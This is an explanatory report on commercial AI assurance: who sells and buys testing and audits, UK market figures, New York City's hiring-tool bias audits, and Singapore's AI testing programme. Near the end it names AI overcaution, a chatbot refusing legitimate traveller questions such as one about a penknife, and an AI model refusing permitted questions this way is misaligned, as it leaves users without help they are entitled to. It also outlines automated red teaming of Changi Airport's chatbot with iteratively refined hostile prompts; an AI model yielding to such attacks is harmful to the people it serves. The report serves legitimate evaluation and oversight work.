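# Commercial AI Risk Evaluation for Businesses and Governments

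## What these firms sell and who buys it

Commercial AI risk evaluation firms test, audit and certify AI systems for a fee. Their customers include banks, hospitals, software companies and ministries. British officials and much of the industry call the wider activity AI assurance. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, defines assurance in *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. A smaller, better-known group of evaluators, including METR, examines the newest models from frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Commercial firms deal mostly with what happens once such a model reaches a customer.

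Suppose a bank is a few weeks away from putting a chatbot on its website. It rents the underlying language model, and its engineers have written the chatbot's instructions, connected it to the bank's product documents and customers' account records, and added a filter to catch bad answers. The bank is holding up the launch because it worries that the chatbot may give a customer wrong advice, for example that closing a savings account early carries no penalty, or that someone may get it to reveal another customer's details.

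In the industry, the company that made the model is called the developer. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to the public. The customer interacts with the application, which is the model plus the instructions, data sources, tools and safeguards around it.

The developer has tested its model, often at length, and the bank can read the results, which cover matters such as how well the model reasons and whether it will help someone make a weapon. But the developer has never seen the bank's table of fees or tested the model with the bank's files and search system. If the chatbot quotes last year's penalty, the cause may be an old document in those files or a search step that fetched the page for a different account. Leaks also depend on permissions that the bank sets, since a model can only disclose account records it has access to.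 The developer's results are still useful, because a model that is easily manipulated will make a worse chatbot whoever deploys it, but they are not enough for the bank to decide whether to launch.

A buyer also cannot decide from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which is what a vendor usually offers when asked how accurate a product is. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* gives the example of a medical transcription tool that does well on clean studio audio but then has to handle accents, background noise and interrupted sentences. Vendors also tune their products to well-known benchmarks, so a high score may reflect preparation for the test. According to the paper, a car dealer who would not give a stopping distance or a crash rating would lose the sale, while an AI vendor who withholds comparable information "loses nothing".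 That is probably too strong, because some buyers in regulated industries now ask for it. Resaro sells tests of AI applications and so has an interest in the argument, but the point about benchmarks still holds.

### What the bank could buy

The most direct purchase is an evaluation, which tests how the application behaves. A tester might write several hundred customer questions with known right answers, put them to the finished chatbot and count the errors. An average error rate is of little use for assessing leaks, because someone trying to cause one will not ask typical questions. To test for leaks, the bank needs red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail or misbehave, as an adversary would. A tester that neither built nor deploys the system is called a third-party evaluator.

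An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria and ends in a report or opinion. It may include testing, but some auditors look mainly at how an organisation governs its AI, including its policies, risk records and sign-off responsibilities. Certification is a statement that a system or organisation meets a published standard. Buyers can easily read too much into it. ISO/IEC 42001, a well-known international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a certified bank could still run a chatbot that gets the fees wrong.

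Accreditation is a statement that a tester or certifier is competent to do its work. UKAS, the national accreditation service, grants it in Britain. As of September 2025, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed by then, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them.

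Whatever it buys, the bank must still decide what is good enough. Two wrong answers in every hundred might be tolerable for questions about branch opening hours but not for questions about mortgages. An internal chatbot also needs less resistance to hostile users than a public one, as Partnership on AI and Resaro point out, so no single pass mark would suit both. Test results also go out of date, because the developer may update the model and the bank will update its documents. Yet Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, an account of an industry summit in Glasgow in March 2026, that customers request monitoring after launch less than any other assurance service.

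### The sellers

Firms have entered this market from several older trades. Specialist testers such as Resaro build an evaluation around one customer's application. Resaro's published cases include a chatbot for official statistics, a legal research assistant and a maritime surveillance system. Security companies sell red teaming, and often software to block the attacks they find. Benchmark companies run many competing products through the same tasks, which is most useful to a buyer who has not yet chosen one. Accounting and consulting firms bring their existing clients and their auditing practices. *Where are we now with AI assurance* (2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes the market as a considerable opportunity for the institute's members.

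The British Standards Institution, a certifier, offers assessments of a system's algorithms, models and datasets, and uses the international standard ISO/IEC 24027 to measure bias. Insurers are both sellers and buyers in this market. Armilla, for instance, sells liability cover to companies that deploy AI and performance warranties to companies that sell it, and an insurer offering either product has reason to want the system tested.

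These categories overlap. IAPP's *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026), from a professional association for privacy and AI governance, sorts vendors by function instead (policy and compliance, technical assessment, auditing, consulting) and acknowledges that many work across several. The differences matter to a buyer such as the bank because a document headed "AI audit" might reflect very different amounts of work. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of British regulators, interviewed assurance providers for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024). It found that large firms were more likely to offer a full technical audit with tailored recommendations, while smaller and less experienced ones often sold a "hands-off governance audit".

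According to the interviews, many providers also offer to fix the weaknesses they find. This saves the customer from having to find a second supplier, but it also gives the provider a reason to find faults it can fix, and later to approve its own fixes.

Buyers such as banks currently struggle to tell good testers from bad ones. The UK government acknowledges that the quality of what is on sale is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum study in which as many as 38% of AI governance tools may have used metrics that could themselves cause harm. The government's roadmap covers three remedies. Certifying each assurance process, such as a bias audit, would make services more consistent, but it is slow and costly. A comparable scheme in cybersecurity takes six months to a year on average. Certification could also imply a consensus on method that does not exist. Accrediting whole firms would require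 standards, and few exist so far. The government therefore chose to start with individual practitioners, through a code of ethics and a skills framework that might later support a professional certificate.

A consortium under BCS, Britain's chartered institute for computing, began that work in June 2026. The government is also paying for better methods. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports £10.5 million for a centre at the National Physical Laboratory, from the £11 million innovation fund promised in the roadmap.

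### The buyers

A deployer such as the bank wants to know whether to launch the chatbot, repair it or wait. It needs detailed results, including every question the chatbot got wrong, and has good reason to keep them private. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study of the British market by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals among specialist firms' main customers. Demand is most developed where companies already run other risk checks, so an AI test fits into a process they know.

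A software vendor, by contrast, uses the same test to help sell its product. If the bank had bought its chatbot ready-made, the vendor would face the same questions from every bank it approached, and showing them all one result would save a great deal of work. The vendor wants a short, recognisable result, such as a pass or a certificate. A bad result doesn't help it sell unless it can fix the fault and test again. The pressure on vendors seems to be growing. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association, techUK, says procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts and investors are asking for assurance evidence before they invest.

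Public bodies that deploy AI have the same needs as the bank, and must also account for what they buy. Their purchasing rules can also shape the market. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that some uses, especially in critical national infrastructure, will require British assurance firms. It proposes that the government's AI Security Institute help set the requirements and that UKAS certify the firms that meet them. Buyers would then have a list of certified suppliers, who could also use the certification to show private customers the quality of their work.

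An insurer wants to know how often a system will fail and what each failure will cost. Before offering cover, it asks for proof that the customer has validated the system, monitors it and can respond to an incident, according to techUK's *Understanding AI insurance and the role it plays in AI assurance*. A transcript of one embarrassing conversation might be just what the bank's engineers need, but it is not much help in setting a premium.

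The bank's customers do not buy these services, though much of the work is for their benefit. In focus groups with 35 members of the public, DSIT found that people mostly looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand or a quality mark. They cared as much about who had done the checking as how it was done, and thought assurance would not be trustworthy if it came only from a profit-seeking developer.

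### The size of the market

The best figures are for the UK, where the September 2025 roadmap put the market at 524 firms and £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. (Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus what they spend on goods and services from others.) The roadmap said the firms employed about 12,500 people and that the market could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to widespread AI adoption came down.

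The count of 524 firms and the £1.01 billion come from a DSIT study of November 2024, which predates the roadmap and uses a broad definition. The consultancy Frontier Economics made the economic estimates. Of the 524 firms, 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms with assurance as one line of business, 84 are specialists, and 33 are organisations that adopt AI and do assurance in-house. The £1.01 billion is therefore far too high as an estimate of independent checking. The specialists' £0.36 billion is closer, but it includes advice and training as well as tests, and excludes any independent work by the diversified firms.

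The growth figures also need care. DSIT compared its count of 84 specialists with the 17 in a 2023 government study and concluded that this part of the market had grown significantly, but the two studies may have counted differently. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projects a market of £6.53 billion by 2035, assuming the growth of the previous five years continues. That is about 18% or 19% a year from 2024. Reaching the roadmap's £18.8 billion would require growth of roughly 30% a year for eleven years and a change in AI adoption that the government only partly controls. The lower figure is safer to quote, though it is still an extrapolation from a short history. DSIT's estimate of unmet demand shows how uncertain the market's size is, ranging from £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion a year.

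No newer count has replaced these. techUK was still using the 2024 value in June 2026, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri were still using the 2024 jobs figure in November. Some sources misreport the forecast. Cavanaugh and Camilleri bring its target year forward to 2030, and Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* applies it to the whole AI market.

Security is the only part of this market with more recent figures. The UK government's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* found 66 UK firms that sell protection for AI systems. The government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) describes rapid growth since then, and the security blog AI Shield Daily (2026) cites it for a 68% rise, which would mean about 111 firms. Some of the increase may reflect better searching, since the researchers did extra work to identify such companies.

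### Why demand is low

techUK calls demand for assurance "real and growing", as a trade association might. Partnership on AI is gloomier. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, published in March 2026, concludes that organisations buy much less independent assurance than its value would justify, and Pratt, who works there, calls demand "currently low". Both can be right. techUK has in mind defence, finance, health and other closely regulated fields, and a rise in those is compatible with very little buying elsewhere.

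The Partnership on AI report names three things that make an organisation pay for an outside check: commercial advantage, regulation and liability. *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, by Wahl (2026), an employee of the insurer Armilla, is the fullest public account of its reasoning and says that none of the three yet works well enough.

Commercial advantage is the oldest motive for buying AI evaluations. The providers who spoke to the DRCF in 2024 named reputation as their customers' main reason for buying. But reputation only motivates a company that can imagine being embarrassed, and Wahl thinks most businesses underestimate that risk. Regulation is a more direct motive, and the same providers thought it was becoming more important, citing the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits. Rules differ between countries, however, so many companies are waiting to see which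 will apply to them before they spend anything.

Liability should encourage companies to be careful through the fear of damages and the price of insurance. For now, most policies don't mention AI, so a bank that has tested its chatbot thoroughly may well pay the same premium as one that hasn't. To price the risk properly and charge the careful bank less, insurers need reliable measurements, which the assurance market has yet to supply.

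Several barriers underlie these weak motives, and the simplest is ignorance. Many deployers outside finance and healthcare do not clearly understand what could go wrong, and some that do are unaware they can hire an outside tester. In DSIT's 2024 survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, 98% were familiar with risk assessments, 94% with performance testing, and 62% with bias audits. Only 35% were familiar with red teaming, the kind of test most likely to expose a leak of customer data. Awareness has probably risen since.

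Confidentiality is harder to deal with. Developers hesitate to show outsiders their models and documentation, and deployers hesitate to hand over commercially sensitive data. The bank has both problems. A tester can learn a good deal by using the chatbot as a customer would, but to find out why it gave a wrong answer, the tester needs the bank's instructions, documents and logs, and possibly information about a model owned by another company with which the tester has no contract. Providers told the DRCF that access was especially difficult when a third party had supplied the system. Some got round this by placing their own staff in the client's team or working through remote access. Others had the client write access into its contract with the supplier, which the bank would need to do before signing.

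Model developers also employ their own red teamers and evaluators, who know the system well and don't take its secrets outside the company. Wahl argues that outside examiners have a kind of credibility with customers, regulators and the public that internal ones lack. This matters when a company needs to convince someone else, but if a bank only wants to find its chatbot's faults, a capable internal team may do it better and sooner. DSIT makes a stronger argument against relying on in-house teams. It points out that they may accept more or less risk than the system's users would, and so misjudge how much to invest in assurance.

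At the Glasgow summit, Partnership on AI asked workshop participants which measures looked most promising for raising demand for AI assurance. Legislation came first, chosen by 46% of the 76 respondents, followed by public registers of AI uses together with incident reporting, at 41%. Insurance and legal protection for companies that undergo assurance drew less support. People who attend a workshop on AI assurance have more reason than most to favour a law that requires others to buy it.

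## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires some companies to buy an outside check of AI software that helps choose whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and has enforced them since July 2023. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets three conditions for using such software: a bias audit within the past year, public information about that audit, and notices to candidates. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

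The duty falls on the employer or employment agency that deploys the tool, although most employers rent these tools from a vendor. A city can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over a software company based elsewhere. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's official guidance, explains that the law applies to jobs based at least part of the time in a New York City office and to remote jobs attached to one.

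The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, it does so when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The law covers tools that screen out weak applications as well as those that make the final choice, but not tools that search a résumé database for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied.

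An employer that uses a covered tool must have it audited every year. It must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results for each group. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify candidates who live in the city. It does not have to offer them a human review instead unless another law requires one.

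Auditors need no licence, and the city keeps no list of approved ones. They cannot work for the employer or the vendor, hold a significant financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. In practice the audit fee does not count as such an interest, so the audited company chooses and pays its own auditor, which is known as the auditee-pays model. California's later laws on AI auditors also address independence.

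Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues give a minimum of $500, while the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) reports a city penalty schedule that starts at $375. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so employers cannot easily work out how much they could be fined. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day.

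### The impact ratio

The main calculation the law requires is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 divided by 0.40, or 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants in place of the selection rate. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. Singapore's pilot programme for testing business AI applications has also used impact ratios.

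Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so the 0.75 in the example would invite questions. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has called the threshold "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

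In a small sample, a few selections can also move a ratio across the threshold. If the tool had selected two more women, their ratio would have been 0.81 instead of 0.75. Even a tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap as wide as the actual one by chance about one time in five or six. DCWP has set no specific requirement for statistical significance.

A good impact ratio does not show that a tool can pick good candidates, because software that chose people at random would score close to 1 for every large group. To find out whether a tool works, an auditor would have to measure things like how often it rejects qualified people, which the law doesn't require. The law also doesn't require audits to cover age or disability. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20% of impact ratios for this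 reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

The rules allow an audit to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at a single employer. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose one large employer selects half of its 900 male and half of its 900 female applicants, while a small one selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.50 at the small employer, but 0.96 in the pooled data. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into the audit on its website.

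Many applicants also decline to give their race or sex. If 20 more people in the first example had left the question blank and all were women, the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.60, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.10, if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues applied the same reasoning to published audits, 83% of which lacked demographic data for some applicants. Where they could do the calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty in ratios that employers publish to three decimal places.

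An auditor may use test data when there is too little real data, and the city has set no requirements for test data. In one audit that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so a ratio calculated from them could not measure how the tool treats real applicants.

### How BABL AI carries out an audit

The rules set the formula but leave much of the rest to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists open questions about how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. BABL AI, a specialist firm in Iowa City founded in 2018, has published its own answers to these questions. It produced 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, behind Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group with 20% each.

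*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, all affiliated with BABL, describes the audit method. The auditors first learn how the tool works through a questionnaire or interviews. The client then submits documents to show that it meets a list of criteria, and the auditors ask for more where the evidence is weak. Next, they check whether the evidence is true, for example by inspecting logs or watching the client's staff rerun the calculation. Finally, they write a report that gives an opinion on each criterion.

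Under this method, the client tests its own software and BABL checks the testing. Lam and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that auditors who ran the tests themselves would have to judge their own work. They concede that direct testing by the auditor may guard better against rubber-stamping. BABL now sells both kinds of audit. *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* (Brown, 2026) describes direct testing as the more thorough option. Brown is BABL's chief executive and co-wrote the framework. Most engagements take five to eight weeks.

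BABL's criteria cover much more than the ratio. The bias testing criteria require the client to justify its choice of data, its definition of a successful candidate and the settings at which it tested the tool. Under the governance criteria, the client has to name someone responsible for the risk of bias, define that person's duties and show that the person has carried them out. It also needs a risk assessment. Lam and colleagues give the example of a tool that displays candidates on numbered pages, where recruiters mostly contact the people on page one. If the client has identified this, the auditors should ask whether its test measures who gets onto the first page, because a more general selection rate might not reveal bias there.

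A July 2025 report covers BABL's audit of Harver's Soft Skills Platform, a set of games that software uses to judge whether a candidate suits a job. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* reproduces the report after an introduction from the vendor. Harver had tested the platform on data from 2024, counting candidates who scored above the 50th percentile as selected. The selection rate was 0.545 for 164,014 men and 0.540 for 119,242 women, a ratio of 0.992. The lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.914, for Asian applicants. BABL passed the platform on bias testing, governance and risk assessment.

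These are good results from a large sample, but the racial comparison is missing at least 126,000 people. The table for sex covers about 283,000 applicants, and the one for race covers only about 157,000.

A tool with a ratio below 0.8 can still pass BABL's audit if the client explains the likely causes, because BABL's opinion is about whether the client did its testing properly. BABL states in its report that it did not certify the model as "bias-free" and took no position on whether Local Law 144 covers the model. The vendor nonetheless writes in its introduction that the audit shows its tools are "fair and unbiased", so a job applicant who reads only the first few pages will see a stronger claim than the auditor made.

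Gerchick and colleagues criticise an auditor, identifiable from their references as BABL, for issuing passes when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit by the firm with a "fail" in any part. The firm may be lenient, or clients may fix their paperwork when the auditors ask for more, or those who fail may not publish.

BABL's advice conflicts with the city's on the use of inferred demographic data. Brown suggests that a vendor without demographic data might infer it from other information about applicants, with advice from a privacy specialist, but DCWP's guidance rules out inferred data for these audits.

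### How many employers comply

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as job seekers would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

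That is about 5%, and the true share may be lower, because the sample came from a list that included companies already known to have posted audits. The sample also leans towards employers of Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

The figure is not a compliance rate. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, but it may also have no such software, or believe that its software falls outside the law. It may also have posted the audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count only the employers that comply. When the researchers wrote to employers to check their findings, 26 replied, and 23 of them said that the law did not apply to them.

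Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Of the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find a 2024 successor for just 13, although the law requires a new audit every year. Most reports also left out the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires them to give.

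The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. DCWP's staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

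DCWP also relied on complaints to find violations, but few complaints could reach it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. Job seekers can also rarely tell whether an employer has used a covered tool, which makes it hard for them to complain.

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also reports. According to Brown, the agency had signalled by April 2026 that it would take a more active approach and use federal filings as a source of leads. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert published in November, describes more money, more staff and more aggressive enforcement under the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine. The alert covers the agency's work in general, so it is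 weaker evidence than a fine under this law would be. DCI and BABL sell bias audits and the law firms sell advice about them, so all have some interest in making enforcement sound imminent. The audit duty has not changed, though New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### What auditors can sell

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and this limits the market for audits more than the weak enforcement does. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, explains that a company can properly consider itself outside the law if human managers play the predominant role in its decisions. Two employers could rent the same software and get the same scores, yet only one would need an audit. An employer can therefore avoid an audit by changing its hiring process,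 or merely by describing it differently.

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that other employers stopped using these tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it still used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Dropping the tools may protect applicants if human recruiters are fairer, but it creates no work for auditors.

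An employer that buys an audit can still withhold a bad result. Publishing a ratio of 0.75 would give the EEOC and rejected applicants evidence they could use in a discrimination case, while withholding it risks a fine that has so far been unlikely and would probably cost less than losing such a case. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which several auditors described clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. They also mention an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

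The published results fit this account only in part. Wright and colleagues collected 386 ratios and found only nine below 0.8, although some auditors believed that many or most tools on the market would break the four-fifths rule. But Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits in their larger collection. The two findings are compatible, because the reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each and a single low ratio puts an audit in the 53%. Many employers evidently publish unflattering results, and some very likely withhold theirs, but nobody can measure how common withholding is.

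All this makes the public report hard for an auditor to sell on its own. Clients are more willing to buy a private diagnosis, because they learn about a problem before a regulator does. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside counsel review their existing audits under legal privilege, which would help keep any faults confidential.

Vendors are the other promising customers for auditors, even though the law places no duty on them. Brown's guide is written mainly for vendors, and it reports that large employers increasingly ask for audit documents before they buy. An employer that already uses a vendor's software but contributed no data to the vendor's audit will generally still need its own audit. A vendor that dislikes its result can choose another auditor the next year. Brown calls the annual renewal "an ongoing compliance partnership", and an auditor that hopes to be rehired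 has a reason to be lenient. The published reports show little sign that clients switch auditors to get better results, since nearly all clients with reports from both 2023 and 2024 kept the same auditor, but those satisfied with their results would have had no reason to switch.

Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish every audit in one place. An employer could then no longer quietly withhold a bad result. It could still claim that its tool was not covered, so Wright and colleagues propose extending the law to any system that turns applicant data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the output. Bills in the state legislature would close the same gap and let applicants sue vendors as well as employers.

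*States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that since January 2026, an Illinois employer violates civil rights law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, and must tell employees when it uses AI for employment decisions. This gives Illinois employers a strong reason to test their software, but unlike New York City's law, the Illinois law does not require them to hire an independent auditor or publish the results.

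## Singapore's programme for testing business AI applications

Testing of business AI is voluntary in Singapore, whereas New York City requires employers to buy an audit. Singapore's government has tried to make testing easier to buy, first by pairing companies with testing firms and, since October 2026, by also accrediting the firms. The AI Verify Foundation runs the programme. It is a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that regulates and promotes Singapore's telecoms, media and technology industries.

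The programme began with a pilot between March and May 2025, in which companies that deployed generative AI worked with specialist firms to test it, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Seventeen deployers took part, including Standard Chartered, Changi Airport Group and a hospital, along with 16 testing firms. Each application had to be in use or heading for launch, and the tester had to come from outside the organisations that built or deployed it. The test had to cover the whole application, not just the underlying language model, and a review of the company's policies did not count as a test.

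A standing service, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed later in 2025. It offers introductions and guidance, and the tests run on the deployer's or the tester's systems. The AI Verify Foundation (2026) counted 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. That total probably includes the pilot's 17, because the latest group had 13. The newer applications include an AI agent for hiring, a chatbot that gives children emotional support and a legal research tool that Resaro tested. Three deployers from the pilot came back, each with a different tester than before. They evidently thought testing was worth repeating, but the change of tester is weak evidence of how satisfied they were, because the foundation often matches deployers with testers.

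The organisers charge nothing, but testers may charge the deployer. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a guide for participants from AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, warns that a testing firm that has already done one free test may want to make money from the next. When the guide was published, the organisers were working towards paying part of the deployer's bill, giving preference to tests carried out in Singapore. The deployer is still the tester's customer, as in New York.

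The main difference from New York is that the results stay private. Only the deployer and the tester see them, and the organisers did not ask for access during the pilot. A regulator may watch unless the participant refuses. In return, participants publish how they tested, including the risks, methods, difficulties and hours of work. Because the results are private, it is fairly safe for a deployer to let a tester look hard for faults, and the tester can report them without embarrassing a client in public. The published cases are good evidence of how firms test business AI, but they give almost no evidence of how safe it is, because outsiders cannot tell how well the 30 applications did, how many faults the testers found or whether the deployers fixed them.

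### Designing a test

The AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot describes four choices every tester has to make: which risks to test for, what to measure, which inputs to give the application and how to score its outputs.

The deployers chose the risks, and the testers covered as many as time allowed. Inaccuracy, which included incomplete or inconsistent answers, came up in 15 of the 17 applications. Breaches of industry rules or company policy came up in nine, as did unsafe content. Reputational damage and unfair bias came up in five each, security and disclosure of private data in three each, and lack of transparency towards users in one. Most of the applications served a company's own staff, often by summarising documents or answering questions about them, so it makes sense that inaccuracy worried deployers more than attacks did. Some teams started from a long standard list of risks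 and cut it down, which helps if a regulator later asks why they left something out. Others started by asking what would hurt the business or its users, which was usually quicker.

Testers then need a metric for each risk, meaning a number that shows how bad the problem is. The testing firm Fairly used impact ratios, the measure in New York's law, to test a tool that screens job candidates. PwC tested a Standard Chartered application that drafts emails to wealthy clients. PwC counted invented and contradictory statements, and ran the same inputs repeatedly to see how similar the drafts were. Testers need the error count as well as the similarity measure, because an application can make the same mistake every time.

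Testers drew their inputs from four types of sources, and many used more than one. The foundation's chart shows simulation in ten applications, application-specific test data in nine, red teaming in seven and public benchmarks in five. But the report's summary describes application-specific data as the most common. Simulation means generating many realistic but unusual requests from simulated users who, unlike a red team, are not trying to cause harm.

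Testers rarely used public benchmarks, because most deployers wanted to know how accurate the application was on their own documents. They reserved benchmarks for risks that are similar across companies, such as toxic content and insecure code. Benchmarks also consist mostly of single questions, while many failures appear only after several turns of conversation.

IMDA takes the same view in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines, developed from the pilot, for applications built on large language models (LLMs). The kit covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some of these, but none for bias or data leaks, because those risks depend on what the application decides and what data it can access. IMDA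 also sets no single pass mark for all applications and tells each organisation to choose its own before testing.

Many AI testing firms may simply run open-source datasets or generic attacks against a client's system, according to Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Leung has a commercial interest in this criticism because Vulcan sells customised tests, but the pilot independently supports it.

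Making test data was the hardest part. Thirteen of the 17 teams named it, far more than named any other difficulty. Companies often lacked past records, or had records that needed anonymising or new labels from an expert. Most tests had a few hundred cases, and many took 50 to 100 hours of work in total.

A few hundred cases are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. Catching a failure that happens 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that Guardrails AI's co-founder gives in the pilot report and IMDA repeats in its starter kit. If each prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the failure, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* prompts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 63% for 10,000 prompts.

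The same formula applies to the small test sets that IMDA suggests, which start at 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic. An application that gets 5% of such questions wrong would answer all 30 correctly about one time in five.

### Changi Airport's chatbot

AskMax, the chatbot on Changi Airport's website and app, answers questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. One filter screens the question, a search step fetches the relevant airport information, a language model writes an answer and another filter checks it. According to the AI Verify Foundation's case study, the airport's operator was most concerned about users' safety, public trust and its own reputation. The operator worked with two testers.

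PRISM Eval, a firm in Paris, did the red teaming with software that writes a hostile prompt, then uses the chatbot's reply to refine the prompt and get a more harmful answer. The software sent AskMax about 27,000 prompts in six areas, including hate, illegal activities and disinformation. A language model scored the replies from −2 (complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps needed to get a harmful reply, so a higher number meant a more robust chatbot.

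The airport had no standard for how high the number should be. PRISM Eval compared AskMax with the language models on its own leaderboard, but the comparison was loose because those models have no airport documents or filters. The airport relied instead on its own expectations of quality. PRISM Eval had also designed the software mainly for testing models, so a good result would not rule out weaknesses in the chatbot's filters or search step. The case study recommends adding attacks that suit a complete chatbot.

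The airport also wanted to know how often AskMax refused questions for no good reason, because a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score on PRISM Eval's test but be useless to travellers. For example, a filter that reacts to any mention of knives could block a question about whether a penknife can go in hand luggage, even though the airport's own pages answer it.

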